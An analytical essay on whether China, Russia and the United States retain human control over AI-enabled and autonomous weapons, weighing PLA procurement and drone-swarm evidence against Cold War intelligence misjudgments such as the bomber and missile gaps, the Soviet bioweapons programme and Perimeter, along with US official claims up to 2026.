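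In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also implausible because it would give the human team about 17 seconds per scenario, whereas real planners study a few options closely. The system was presumably doing a different and shallower task. People would still choose among the results, but a commander who sees one recommendation distilled from 10,000 runs has few ways to challenge it.

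### One operator and eighty drones

Swarms attract the most attention because one person seems to command so many weapons. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), reports that the PLA has been discussing since at least 2020 how a single command node could coordinate dozens of drones at once. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft simultaneously at distances of over 200 miles. In 2020 a Chinese online marketplace for drones advertised SwarmLink, a network gateway said to support more than 300 vehicles.

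A command node is a post that may have several people in it, so one node does not necessarily mean one operator. If a single operator did run 80 armed drones, software would have to fly them, keep them apart and probably divide up the work, because nobody can steer 80 aircraft by hand. A high ratio of drones to operators is therefore strong evidence of that kind of autonomy, but much weaker evidence about who chooses the targets.

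Whether one person could approve every attack depends on how long each decision takes and how quickly the drones arrive. If the operator needs ten seconds to look at a drone's video and decide, approving 80 attacks takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The operator could manage this if the drones reached their targets over the course of an hour. If all 80 arrived within the same minute, the operator would have three-quarters of a second for each, and approval would be a formality or would not happen.

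The number of decisions may also be much smaller than the number of drones, because some of the 80 may be scouts, decoys or radio relays, and ten may attack the same ship. As described, the PLA's request gives the number of aircraft and the distance, but not how many would carry weapons or how quickly they would strike. Without those figures, the 80-to-one ratio doesn't show whether a person would choose every target or none.

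In October 2020 the PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets". CSET could not tell what an engagement involving them would look like. The name suggests the army may have wanted a swarm to practise shooting at, which would make the order a purchase for air defence.

### What Chinese experts say is going wrong

Some Chinese specialists doubt that the PLA can do what the demonstrations suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, arms-industry researchers 16, and academics at other universities 12. The remaining 11 listed a different affiliation or none.

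The writers name several problems:

- The PLA has trouble collecting, managing and analysing military data.
- It needs better high-end sensors.
- Its technical standards and its methods of testing are not rigorous enough.
- Its networks may not be secure, and its communications may fail in an intense war.
- AI systems are not yet trustworthy, and could hit friendly troops, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war.

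The method could exaggerate these problems. When an article only recommended that China develop some technology, Bresnick counted this as a sign that China lacked it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Engineers everywhere, though, recommend more research in their own field. But censorship would remove the harshest criticism. Bresnick does not claim that the articles' authors influence the PLA, and some of them may not know about its secret projects.

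Officers who don't trust a program to tell friend from foe have a practical reason to keep a person in charge of it, but worries about communications are a reason to give it more autonomy. CSET suggested in 2021 that the PLA might respond to weak networks by putting AI on the platforms themselves, so that they could operate semi-autonomously or fully autonomously. An army with both problems has to weigh the risk that a drone will turn back when it loses contact against the risk that it will make mistakes on its own.

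At least some of the doubts have lasted. According to Cheung and Lau, Chinese defence researchers complained in 2025 that the compact version of DeepSeek sometimes produced unstable or risky advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments", that test samples were too small to support firm conclusions, and that others could not reproduce results when the network was under stress. Others worried that reasoning nobody can inspect would weaken human oversight of lethal operations. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's larger reasoning model was too big for small autonomous platforms, while other researchers praised DeepSeek's technology as small enough for drones. Bresnick found the same complaints about testing and trust in articles written before ChatGPT was widely known. Lim found that PLA Daily links AI to data quality far more often than it used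 to, which suggests that the data problem also remains.

Target recognition was a particular difficulty in 2020. Chinese research papers reported algorithms that were right more than 80 percent of the time, but many of these had been trained to find stationary objects in images taken from high above. An algorithm that is wrong about one object in five is useful to an analyst who checks its suggestions, but in a missile that nobody can recall it would endanger everyone nearby, including the side that fired it. The PLA also lacked some of the data that weapons need, such as the radar signatures of foreign equipment, partly because it has so little combat experience. Five years of progress in image recognition have surely improved accuracy, but China has not been able to test it in a war.

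### Exports and the American statement of 2019

On 5 November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, told a conference on AI in Washington that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal targeted strikes. His claim was about how the drones were marketed, though it is easy to misread as a claim about what they can do.

Reporters connected Esper's remark with the Blowfish, a small helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan that can carry a machine gun or other weapons. The company's website said that the A2 model could autonomously perform complex combat missions, and listed timed checks on fixed points, reconnaissance within a fixed range, and targeted precision strikes. A customer could take this to mean that the drone hunts for people to shoot, but the list also fits a drone that flies a programmed route and fires at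 a place its crew has entered. Neither the advertisement nor Esper's remark makes clear which is meant.

The American researcher Gregory Allen reported in 2019 that Ziyan had sold the Blowfish A2 to the United Arab Emirates and was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. No published manual, inspection or crew interview shows which functions the delivered drones had, and there is no documented strike in which a Blowfish chose its own target. The evidence is even weaker than for the Kargu-2 in Libya, where UN investigators at least believed that someone had used the weapon.

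The Chinese armed drones known to have seen combat abroad are larger and more conventional. Crews on the ground fly them and fire their missiles, much as American crews do with the Reaper. Iraq has flown the CH-4 against the Islamic State, and Wing Loong IIs bombed targets around Tripoli in support of Haftar in 2019. CSET found that the PLA also buys finished CH-4s through public contracts.

The ASN-301 is a better example of a Chinese autonomous weapon, though it attracts much less attention. It has been on sale for years, and CSET, which lists it among the systems that Chinese suppliers advertise, describes it as a reverse-engineered copy of Israel's Harpy. If it works like the Harpy, it selects the particular radar it attacks. That would put China at the third of the five things that "abandoning human control" could mean, building the capability, which Israel did earlier with the Harpy.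 If PLA units have the ASN-301, China would be at the fourth.

The ASN-301 is also an existing weapon that diplomats in Geneva can ask China about. If its crew can't call it back, it is in neither the category of weapons that China's 2022 paper accepts nor the one it proposes to ban.

### The Pentagon's annual reports

Analysts of all persuasions cite the US Defense Department's annual report on China's military. According to ISW, the department publicly assessed in 2023 that China was prioritising AI-enabled autonomy for its unmanned systems. Probasco and colleagues summarise the 2024 edition as describing "multi-domain precision warfare" as the PLA's core operational concept, in which AI helps to find and strike the weak points of an enemy's military system.

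The Pentagon can draw on intelligence that university researchers never see, so its judgment deserves more weight than theirs on what China is building, but it is also a rival military with an interest in justifying its own budget. Neither of these two assessments specifies who approves an attack. Autonomy in an unmanned system may mean landing on a ship, keeping formation or finding a way home without satellite navigation, so the 2023 sentence does not show that China is removing people from decisions to kill. The concept from 2024 is about speed and precision, which the Pentagon wants for its own forces as well.

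### What purchases can show about intended control

Tenders can show what kind of human control a buyer wants over a weapon. A tender for an armed drone could require the operator to confirm each target, or require a command that calls off an attack. The manufacturer also has to know whether the drone should return to base, circle until contact resumes, or attack the nearest object that matches its target description if its link fails, and the tender could specify this.

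Some PLA procurement requests set exact requirements. One request for cameras required an error rate below one in 10 million, and another required the ability to identify a face from the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. The passages that CSET quotes from requests for targeting and swarm software contain no comparable rule about confirmation, recall or lost links. This is weak evidence that no such rules exist, because the researchers were looking for capabilities and chose their quotations accordingly. Searching the same documents for the Chinese words for "confirm", "abort" and "loss of link" might reveal more about human control than any count of AI contracts. CSET still has the documents, but they are no longer public.

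Spending on communications is more indirect evidence that the PLA wants operators to stay in contact with their drones. It has asked for networks that hold a swarm together, links with low delay, and algorithms to resist jamming. An army that did not plan to control its drones after launch could save much of that money. The system for controlling 80 aircraft at 200 miles is evidence of the same kind, and spending is harder to fake than a statement in a newspaper. But drones in a swarm also need to communicate with each other, and in a tender, a network that keeps them coordinated after they lose contact with the operator looks much like one that maintains that contact.

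The purchases show an army investing widely in software that finds things and advises people. Most of this spending goes into small experiments, many with deadlines of three to six months, and CSET cannot tell which led to equipment that units now use. Requests for robots and autonomous vehicles are the most likely to contain a rule about lost communications links, but CSET has left those for its next study.

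## Past estimates of what rivals would do

Outsiders can't see how Chinese crews set their weapons, so anyone who predicts what those crews would do in a war has to make assumptions. American intelligence officers had the same problem with the Soviet Union for forty years. The US government has since declassified many of their estimates, so historians can compare some of them with what Moscow was doing.

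### How mirror imaging gets into an estimate

The standard account of how analysts misjudge other countries is Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Analysts usually get a question when hard information is still incomplete, and they fill the gaps with what they already believe about how a country behaves. One way they do this is mirror imaging, which often begins with a phrase such as "if I were running the Indian Government". Once analysts have formed a belief, they interpret new evidence through it, mostly without noticing, so an honest analyst can mirror-image for years.

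Analysts who assume a rival thinks as they do tend to see a weapons programme that doesn't exist if they would want the weapon in the rival's place, and to dismiss evidence of a real one if they wouldn't. Both of Heuer's examples are of the second kind. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, discounted it because South Africa had no enemy against which a bomb would be useful. South Africa later built six bombs. In 1998 the agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

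Heuer accepts that mirror imaging may be the only option when analysts have no insight into the other government, but he says they should never be very confident in the result. He also says major intelligence failures usually come from bad analysis rather than too little information. The Cold War record only partly supports him.

### The bomber gap

In 1954 the Soviet Union showed a four-engined jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison, that seemed able to reach the United States. At an air display over Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, in formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence reasoned that about twice as many must exist, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history that accompanies the declassified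 estimates, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand more than once, and those ten were probably all the Bisons they had. Kaplan also mentions this explanation but says nobody has confirmed it.

A national estimate of March 1956 put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the forecast total was more than three times the actual number.

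The drafters said that because the evidence was fragmentary, they had relied partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They assumed that Soviet leaders would feel bound to threaten American nuclear forces, would need bombers to do it, and would therefore build a great many. Analysts also expected Soviet designers to follow the American sequence of bombers, from a copy of the B-29 to an equivalent of the B-52. Kaplan adds that American targeting studies had shown the Soviets would need about 500 bombers for the goals that American intelligence attributed to them, and that analysts tended to accept whatever evidence fitted that number. This is very close to what Heuer warned against. The Soviets chose to concentrate on missiles instead, which the drafters had mentioned as a possible reason to revise their figures.

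CIA economists found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the planes. The Air Force assumed that the factory in Moscow made Bisons in batches of ten. But the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, which suggested batches of five. If the batches had been of ten and the attachés had photographed planes at random, the chance that ten different planes would all have a final digit from 0 to 4 was less than one in a thousand. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

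Photographs taken in the summer of 1956 by the U-2, an American spy plane, disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Yet official estimates stayed too high until the end of 1957. By Kaplan's account, the dispute ended only when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Analysts could then give up the bomber claims without changing their view of Soviet aims, because Moscow now seemed to be pursuing the same aims with missiles.

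The United States built nearly 750 B-52s. It would have built many of them without the mistaken forecast, so nobody can say how much of the spending on them the forecast caused.

### The missile gap

In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence had in effect taken its number for bombers and applied it to missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting in February 1959 that mass production had begun. A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact.

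Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. Bird and Bird reprint their study.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

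For mid-1961, even the low end of the joint forecast was 35 times too high. The agencies disagreed mostly about where in that range the true number lay. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a published extract, the Air Force, the Joint Staff and the State Department's own intelligence bureau favoured the high side. The State Department's copy of the full conclusions shows that every agency agreed more than 200 was unlikely.

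The analysts had seen the Soviets testing the SS-6 missile and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon. Its fuel had to be kept extremely cold, so crews couldn't leave it in the missile for long, and each site needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for a better model.

Some of the evidence had pointed this way. In November 1958 a panel of experts expected another 20 to 30 test flights by the following July, but the Soviets had made only 15 by late August. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range itself. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of construction on that scale. Inlow was also reasoning from the American case,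 but it worked for him because pouring concrete takes labour in any country, whereas governments differ in what they want to do with their missiles.

The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence and said that American intelligence was missing the missile sites. It had some grounds for this, since the U-2 had never photographed most of the areas where missiles might have been. To rule out hidden missiles, the agencies needed pictures of the whole country. Corona, the first American spy satellite, began supplying them in August 1960, when one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 missions had. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

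Estimators also had reasons to prefer particular numbers. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Air Force gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that the agency's staff were misleading him about the number of Soviet tests. But budgets explain only part of the error. The State Department had no missiles to buy and also leaned high, and Kaplan says even the CIA's sceptics rarely doubted that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's.

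Senators were angry when the CIA lowered its forecast of Soviet missile numbers. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had told Congress that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later, the CIA's director testified at a hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. The older figures had been closer to worst-case planning, though politicians had quoted them as predictions.

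After Sputnik, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and the estimates made it hard to choose among them. The search for Soviet missiles also led to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down the plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The missile gap had probably favoured the United States, perhaps since 1959. But Penkovskiy had warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, and by 1970 they had more than a thousand.

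### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. By then, Soviet leaders had decided to start a new offensive programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Many of its scientists worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, on weapons against people, livestock and crops.

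Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, would have led an American to underestimate the Soviet biological weapons programme. Washington had concluded that it could do without germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and Moscow had nuclear ones too. It is hard to tell how many officials reasoned this way, because an unknown number of reports on the subject are still secret, according to the FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

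Soviet officials may have been mirror imaging as well. They suspected that the Americans had never really stopped, and the United States had encouraged this suspicion in the late 1960s with a covert disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". But Moscow also had other motives. Zilinskas describes Soviet biologists who had fallen behind the West and "play[ed] the military card" to get genetic engineering into their laboratories.

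American suspicion grew after April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a once-secret paper by an interagency committee, found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme, with only the State Department not concurring.

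The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on these weapons, to look at the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, he doubted the accident theory. CIA analysts thought the deaths had continued for nearly two months because people had caught the disease in two ways. Meselson saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that this explanation required, so he doubted the sources, most of which were second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. His criticism of the sources was reasonable, but the accident had happened. In the 1990s he led a team that went to Sverdlovsk and traced the deaths to a cloud of spores from the military site.

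American agencies also learned something of the most modern part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. An undated interagency memorandum that the CIA released in 2015 deals with Soviet use of advanced biotechnology to produce agents for war. Clear proof came from insiders when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and when President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

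Russian officials have since gone back to denying the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the Soviet records are still closed. Zilinskas relies heavily on former Biopreparat staff, who knew what they had made. But even their managers lacked the clearance to know why the Politburo had ordered the programme or how the generals planned to use the weapons.

For about twenty years, the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons while others obeyed it, and people in Sverdlovsk died because of work it had promised not to do. Anyone who had taken its signature as proof of compliance would have been badly wrong.

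### Perimeter

Of these four cases, only Perimeter involves a dispute over how much a machine decides. The Soviet Union built it in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Command missiles would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet engineers tested the system in November 1984, and it went on duty early the next year.

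The American public heard of the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand in October 1993, when Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, described it in the New York Times and headlines called it a doomsday machine. The journalist David Hoffman gives the fullest history in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In his account, the command missiles could fly only after the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the command bunker had lost contact with the General Staff. A small crew deep underground would then decide whether to launch.

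Hoffman's main source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on the system. Yarynich said that an officer in that bunker might well refuse to launch, and that he himself would have refused. He also argued that Perimeter made war less likely, since leaders who knew retaliation was assured had less reason to fire on an uncertain radar warning.

Accounts of how Perimeter works are open to doubt because they rest mostly on what retired officers and designers have said, and no outsider has inspected the equipment. John Hines and his colleagues interviewed several of the people involved in the early 1990s. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told them he had favoured a fully automatic version but the General Staff had rejected it. Other interviewees described something closer to an automatic trigger. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that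 Perimeter was still on duty, but his statement doesn't show whether engineers have changed it since the 1980s.

Even if Hoffman is right, the crew's control may have been limited. A few officers cut off from everyone, with instruments showing their country was under nuclear attack, would have had little reason to refuse except conscience. But a person would still have made the decision, so Perimeter would arguably satisfy the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima.

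The United States had its own command missiles from the 1960s until 1991, and, as with Perimeter, people decided whether to launch them. Too little is public about what American agencies believed in the 1980s to say whether they misjudged Perimeter, and nobody has shown that the "doomsday machine" label did any harm. Keeping Perimeter secret did hurt Moscow, because the system could not deter Americans who didn't know about it.

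### What the better estimates rested on

The best evidence was the kind that only one of the competing explanations could produce. Heuer compares good analysis to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor orders the test that will distinguish one possible illness from another. Twenty-eight bombers over Moscow were consistent with either a large fleet or a small one flying in circles, but tail numbers that always stopped at 4 were very hard to reconcile with bombers being built in batches of ten.

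Direct access helped most. Corona satellites photographed the places where missiles would have had to be, and Pasechnik had run one of the laboratories. Insiders' testimony still needs checking, and the agencies did not rely on Penkovskiy alone. According to Zilinskas, German officers who questioned Soviet prisoners about germ weapons in the Second World War collected errors along with much accurate information. Insiders also know only their own part. Pasechnik could describe the germs but not the war plans, and Yarynich could describe the system he had worked on but not the one Russia runs today.

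Governments both overstated and understated their own weapons. Khrushchev claimed missiles he didn't have, and Soviet diplomats signed agreements to give up weapons that their country kept making. Yet when Marshal Voroshilov announced in 1938 that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria, he was broadly telling the truth, which embarrassed his colleagues.

A budget interest is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't show which way the estimate is wrong. The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet forces and exaggerated their size, while the Army and Navy stood to gain from low estimates and were more accurate. After 1969 no American service was competing to build offensive germ weapons, so analysts who suspected Moscow of building them had less to gain from the suspicion, and they were right. But that is only one case, and people who distrusted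 arms control in general had their own reasons to believe the Soviets were cheating.

Heuer is right that the bomber and missile forecasts rested on unexamined assumptions about Soviet goals. Better analysis, including work on tail numbers, corrected the bomber figures. Sceptics inside the CIA had good arguments by 1960 but could not win the debate over missiles until the satellite pictures arrived.

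### Why four cases give no base rate

Two of these four estimates were too high, suspicion was right in the third, and the fourth concerns a public label more than an estimate. These cases don't show how often warnings about rivals are exaggerated. That would take a full list, or a random sample, of American agencies' estimates of rival weapons, with the outcome of each. Historians write about the bomber gap because it was a mistake, and they are less likely to write about an estimate of Soviet tank production that was roughly correct. Even a full list would leave out secret programmes that nobody discovered.

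The four cases also involve one pair of countries over about forty years, and three of them concern whether weapons existed or how many there were, not whether commanders would let weapons choose their targets. Two are precedents for expecting today's claims about China and Russia to be another missile gap, and one is a precedent for expecting another Biopreparat, but these cases don't provide a basis for estimating the odds of either.

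Hindsight makes past analysts look worse than they were. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* notes that critics who already know the outcome overrate how well they would have done. In 1959 the Soviets were testing a missile that could reach New York, and their leader said factories were producing it, so analysts were not foolish to believe him.

### Missiles can be counted

In the missile case, American agencies could find the answer with photographs. A launch site takes months to build and stays where it is, and the agencies could eventually photograph every region where one might be. Satellites can't photograph a drone's autonomous mode, because it is only a setting.

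Perimeter is a much closer precedent for human control of AI weapons than the missile gap. A photograph of the bunker and the command missiles could not have shown whether the officers inside had a decision to make, so we still depend on the accounts of Yarynich and the others who worked on it. Biopreparat was a similar problem, because a plant that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines.

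Software could be harder to expose than either, since a few engineers can write a target-selection program without building anything. But an army that used it routinely would have to train thousands of operators and tell them when they may switch it on, and some of them would be captured, defect or talk. Ukrainian interrogators could already be asking prisoners from Russian drone units what their orders were. The equivalent source on China would be an officer who had seen the rules for a particular weapon and could say what its crew must do when the radio link fails.

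## Who says rivals will drop human control, and on what grounds

American officials have said for more than ten years that China and Russia will let machines decide whom to kill. They mostly gave their reasons in speeches and public reports, so anyone can look up what they cited, whereas Cold War estimates stayed secret for decades.

### Robert Work's hypothesis

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who promoted the Third Offset Strategy, gave the best-known early version of the claim at a Washington think tank on 14 December 2015 (Work 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). He offered as "a hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and don't trust them, so they will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He then asked "Why do I know that?" and answered that the Soviets had meant to completely automate their "reconnaissance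 strike complex", a network of sensors and precise long-range weapons.

Work was describing a single Soviet plan, which can't establish what authoritarian governments do in general. The Soviet General Staff seems to have made the opposite choice on nuclear weapons, since by one insider's account it rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter.

Work also cited China's heavy investment in robotics and autonomy, and a remark by General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, that a "fully roboticized unit" able to operate independently might be possible in the near future. Gerasimov's remark was a forecast. Work was himself announcing American investment in the same technologies, and expected to spend $12 billion to $15 billion on war games, experiments and demonstrations.

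Work added that adversaries were pursuing "enhanced human operations", meaning changes to soldiers themselves rather than better equipment, and that this frightened the Pentagon. An army that invests in better soldiers has hardly dismissed people as the weak link, but Work didn't comment on this tension.

Work inferred how the rivals' leaders would act from the kind of government they run, which none of the three readings quite covers. He thought they reasoned differently from Americans, so this wasn't mirror imaging in the ordinary sense. The Daily Herald reported another version, in which he said authoritarian leaders might like weapons that act independently because a handful of people could then control everything. Chinese officers' writing shows how unreliable such inferences are, since Party control gives reasons both for and against trusting machines.

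Work did not conclude that the United States should follow. He expected people who had grown up in a democracy to beat the automated armies of authoritarian states, and said that humans alone should decide when to use lethal force. He made an exception for defence at machine speed, citing Israel's Iron Dome, whose software predicts where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if it will hit open ground.

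*Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016), a repost of a Breaking Defense article, reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned in August 2016 that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let robots pull the trigger. He worried that Work was too optimistic that people working with machines could beat robots acting without oversight. Army leaders answered that such robots would shoot civilians. Because Kendall said "if", his warning is worst-case planning. He disagreed with Work about step 2 of the claim, whether removing the human brings an advantage. The two could therefore share the same fear about rivals and disagree about what to do.

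### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Work was the commission's vice chair, so its report does not independently confirm his hypothesis.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, found "little evidence" that American competitors had procedures for autonomous weapons as rigorous as the American ones. Russia and China had published nothing like Directive 3000.09, and their procedures were "secret, if they exist at all". This was a fair description of the public record in 2021. But a few lines later the commissioners wrote that competitors "have demonstrated" that they are unlikely to keep the same ethical and legal standards. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs evidence of what those competitors have done.

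The commissioners gave two examples. Russia had sent ground vehicles with limited autonomy to Syria, where they performed badly. This shows that Russia was willing to field poorly tested equipment, which was part of the commissioners' point, but it doesn't show that a vehicle chose a target. The other example was the Blowfish A3, a Chinese helicopter drone whose maker advertised it as capable of autonomous, lethal, targeted strikes. As with its sister model, the A2, it is unclear from the advertisement who picks the target.

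The commissioners' own standard for human control was fairly loose. They wrote that software may complete the remaining steps once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, and that requiring a person to authorise every step would be "neither realistic nor desirable". Russia's diplomats could accept most of that standard. The commission thought the United States was distinguished by its testing, legal review and lawyers who advise commanders. These differences matter, but they support the claim that rivals are less careful, not that they have given up control.

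The commission also opposed a treaty, arguing that nobody could verify compliance and that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the argument, a ban would deny the weapons to the United States and its allies without affecting their adversaries. Critics told the BBC that the commission's proposals risked an "irresponsible" arms race.

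The belief that a rival's promises are empty is very hard to correct, because a refusal confirms it and an agreement doesn't count against it. The commissioners had a point, since a promise that nobody can check is weak evidence, but they still recommended seeking one on nuclear weapons. They wanted China and Russia to declare that only humans would authorise nuclear use, and thought this could be stabilising even without verification. They noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated, and proposed an international pressure campaign if Beijing refused.

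Three years later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons. An observer, as the opening section defines the term, would have revised the claim about China a little, at least for nuclear use. The official American statements of 2026 do not distinguish nuclear use from other military uses of AI.

### What officials claimed in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company whose software it used on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon blacklisted the company. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported at the start of October that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting.

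Anthropic's objection was about reliability, while the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to decide what the armed forces could do. Neither argument depended on facts about China. Washington's position resembles Moscow's in Geneva, where Russia objects to limits set by others. In both cases, refusing outside limits doesn't show how much control the government imposes on its own commanders.

On 5 June, President Trump wrote in the opening section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors deploy AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country, weapon, date or source. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no company may be able to switch off AI that troops depend on. The American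 law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that these provisions target AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The sentence about competitors therefore helps to justify removing limits in the United States.

Trump may have had secret intelligence to support the memorandum's opening claim. But the memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on how foreign countries use and govern AI, which readers would want to see before accepting that claim. The order suggests that the government considered its knowledge incomplete, though agencies also collect more on subjects they already know well.

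The targeting manual of April 2026 was more cautious, warning that adversaries' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg, in the article that NDTV carried, that the revisions drew on exercises, war games and an assessment of the future security environment. War games and exercises mostly reflect how Americans expect a war to go, so we would expect to find mirror imaging there, but a worst-case planner would use them too.

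In November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". IBTimes UK quoted him in its report on the Geneva talks but noted that he was not speaking specifically about autonomous weapons. The remark reflects the same distrust of rivals' commitments as the commission's report and contains no information about rivals' drones.

| Claim | Grounds given in public | Closest reading |
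|---|---|---|
| Work, 2015 | A Soviet plan, a Russian general's forecast, Chinese spending | Inference from the type of regime, with some observation |
| Kendall, 2016 | None in the press account | Worst-case planning |
| NSCAI, 2021 | No published rules, vehicles in Syria, an advertisement | Observation of weak signs, filled out by worst-case planning |
| Targeting manual, April 2026 | Rivals' progress in AI, American war games | Worst-case planning, perhaps with mirror imaging |
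| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | None | Worded as observation, impossible to sort |

The sorting is least certain for the two statements from 2026. The manual isn't public, so readers have only the passages that Bloomberg quoted. The memorandum cites nothing, so it could rest on good intelligence or on an assumption. It doesn't mention the best public evidence for its claim, the Russian V2U drones with no means of communication that Ukrainians had recovered more than six months earlier. Someone who had followed the evidence would have had good reason to name Russia and leave out China.

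### What American policy requires of Americans

U.S. policy bears on whether American officials are projecting their own thinking onto rivals. Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Gallego reminded the defense secretary in June that it also aims to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website.

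That review is less of a barrier than it sounds. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no programme had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Two years later, the commission still cited the review as a reason for confidence in American weapons.

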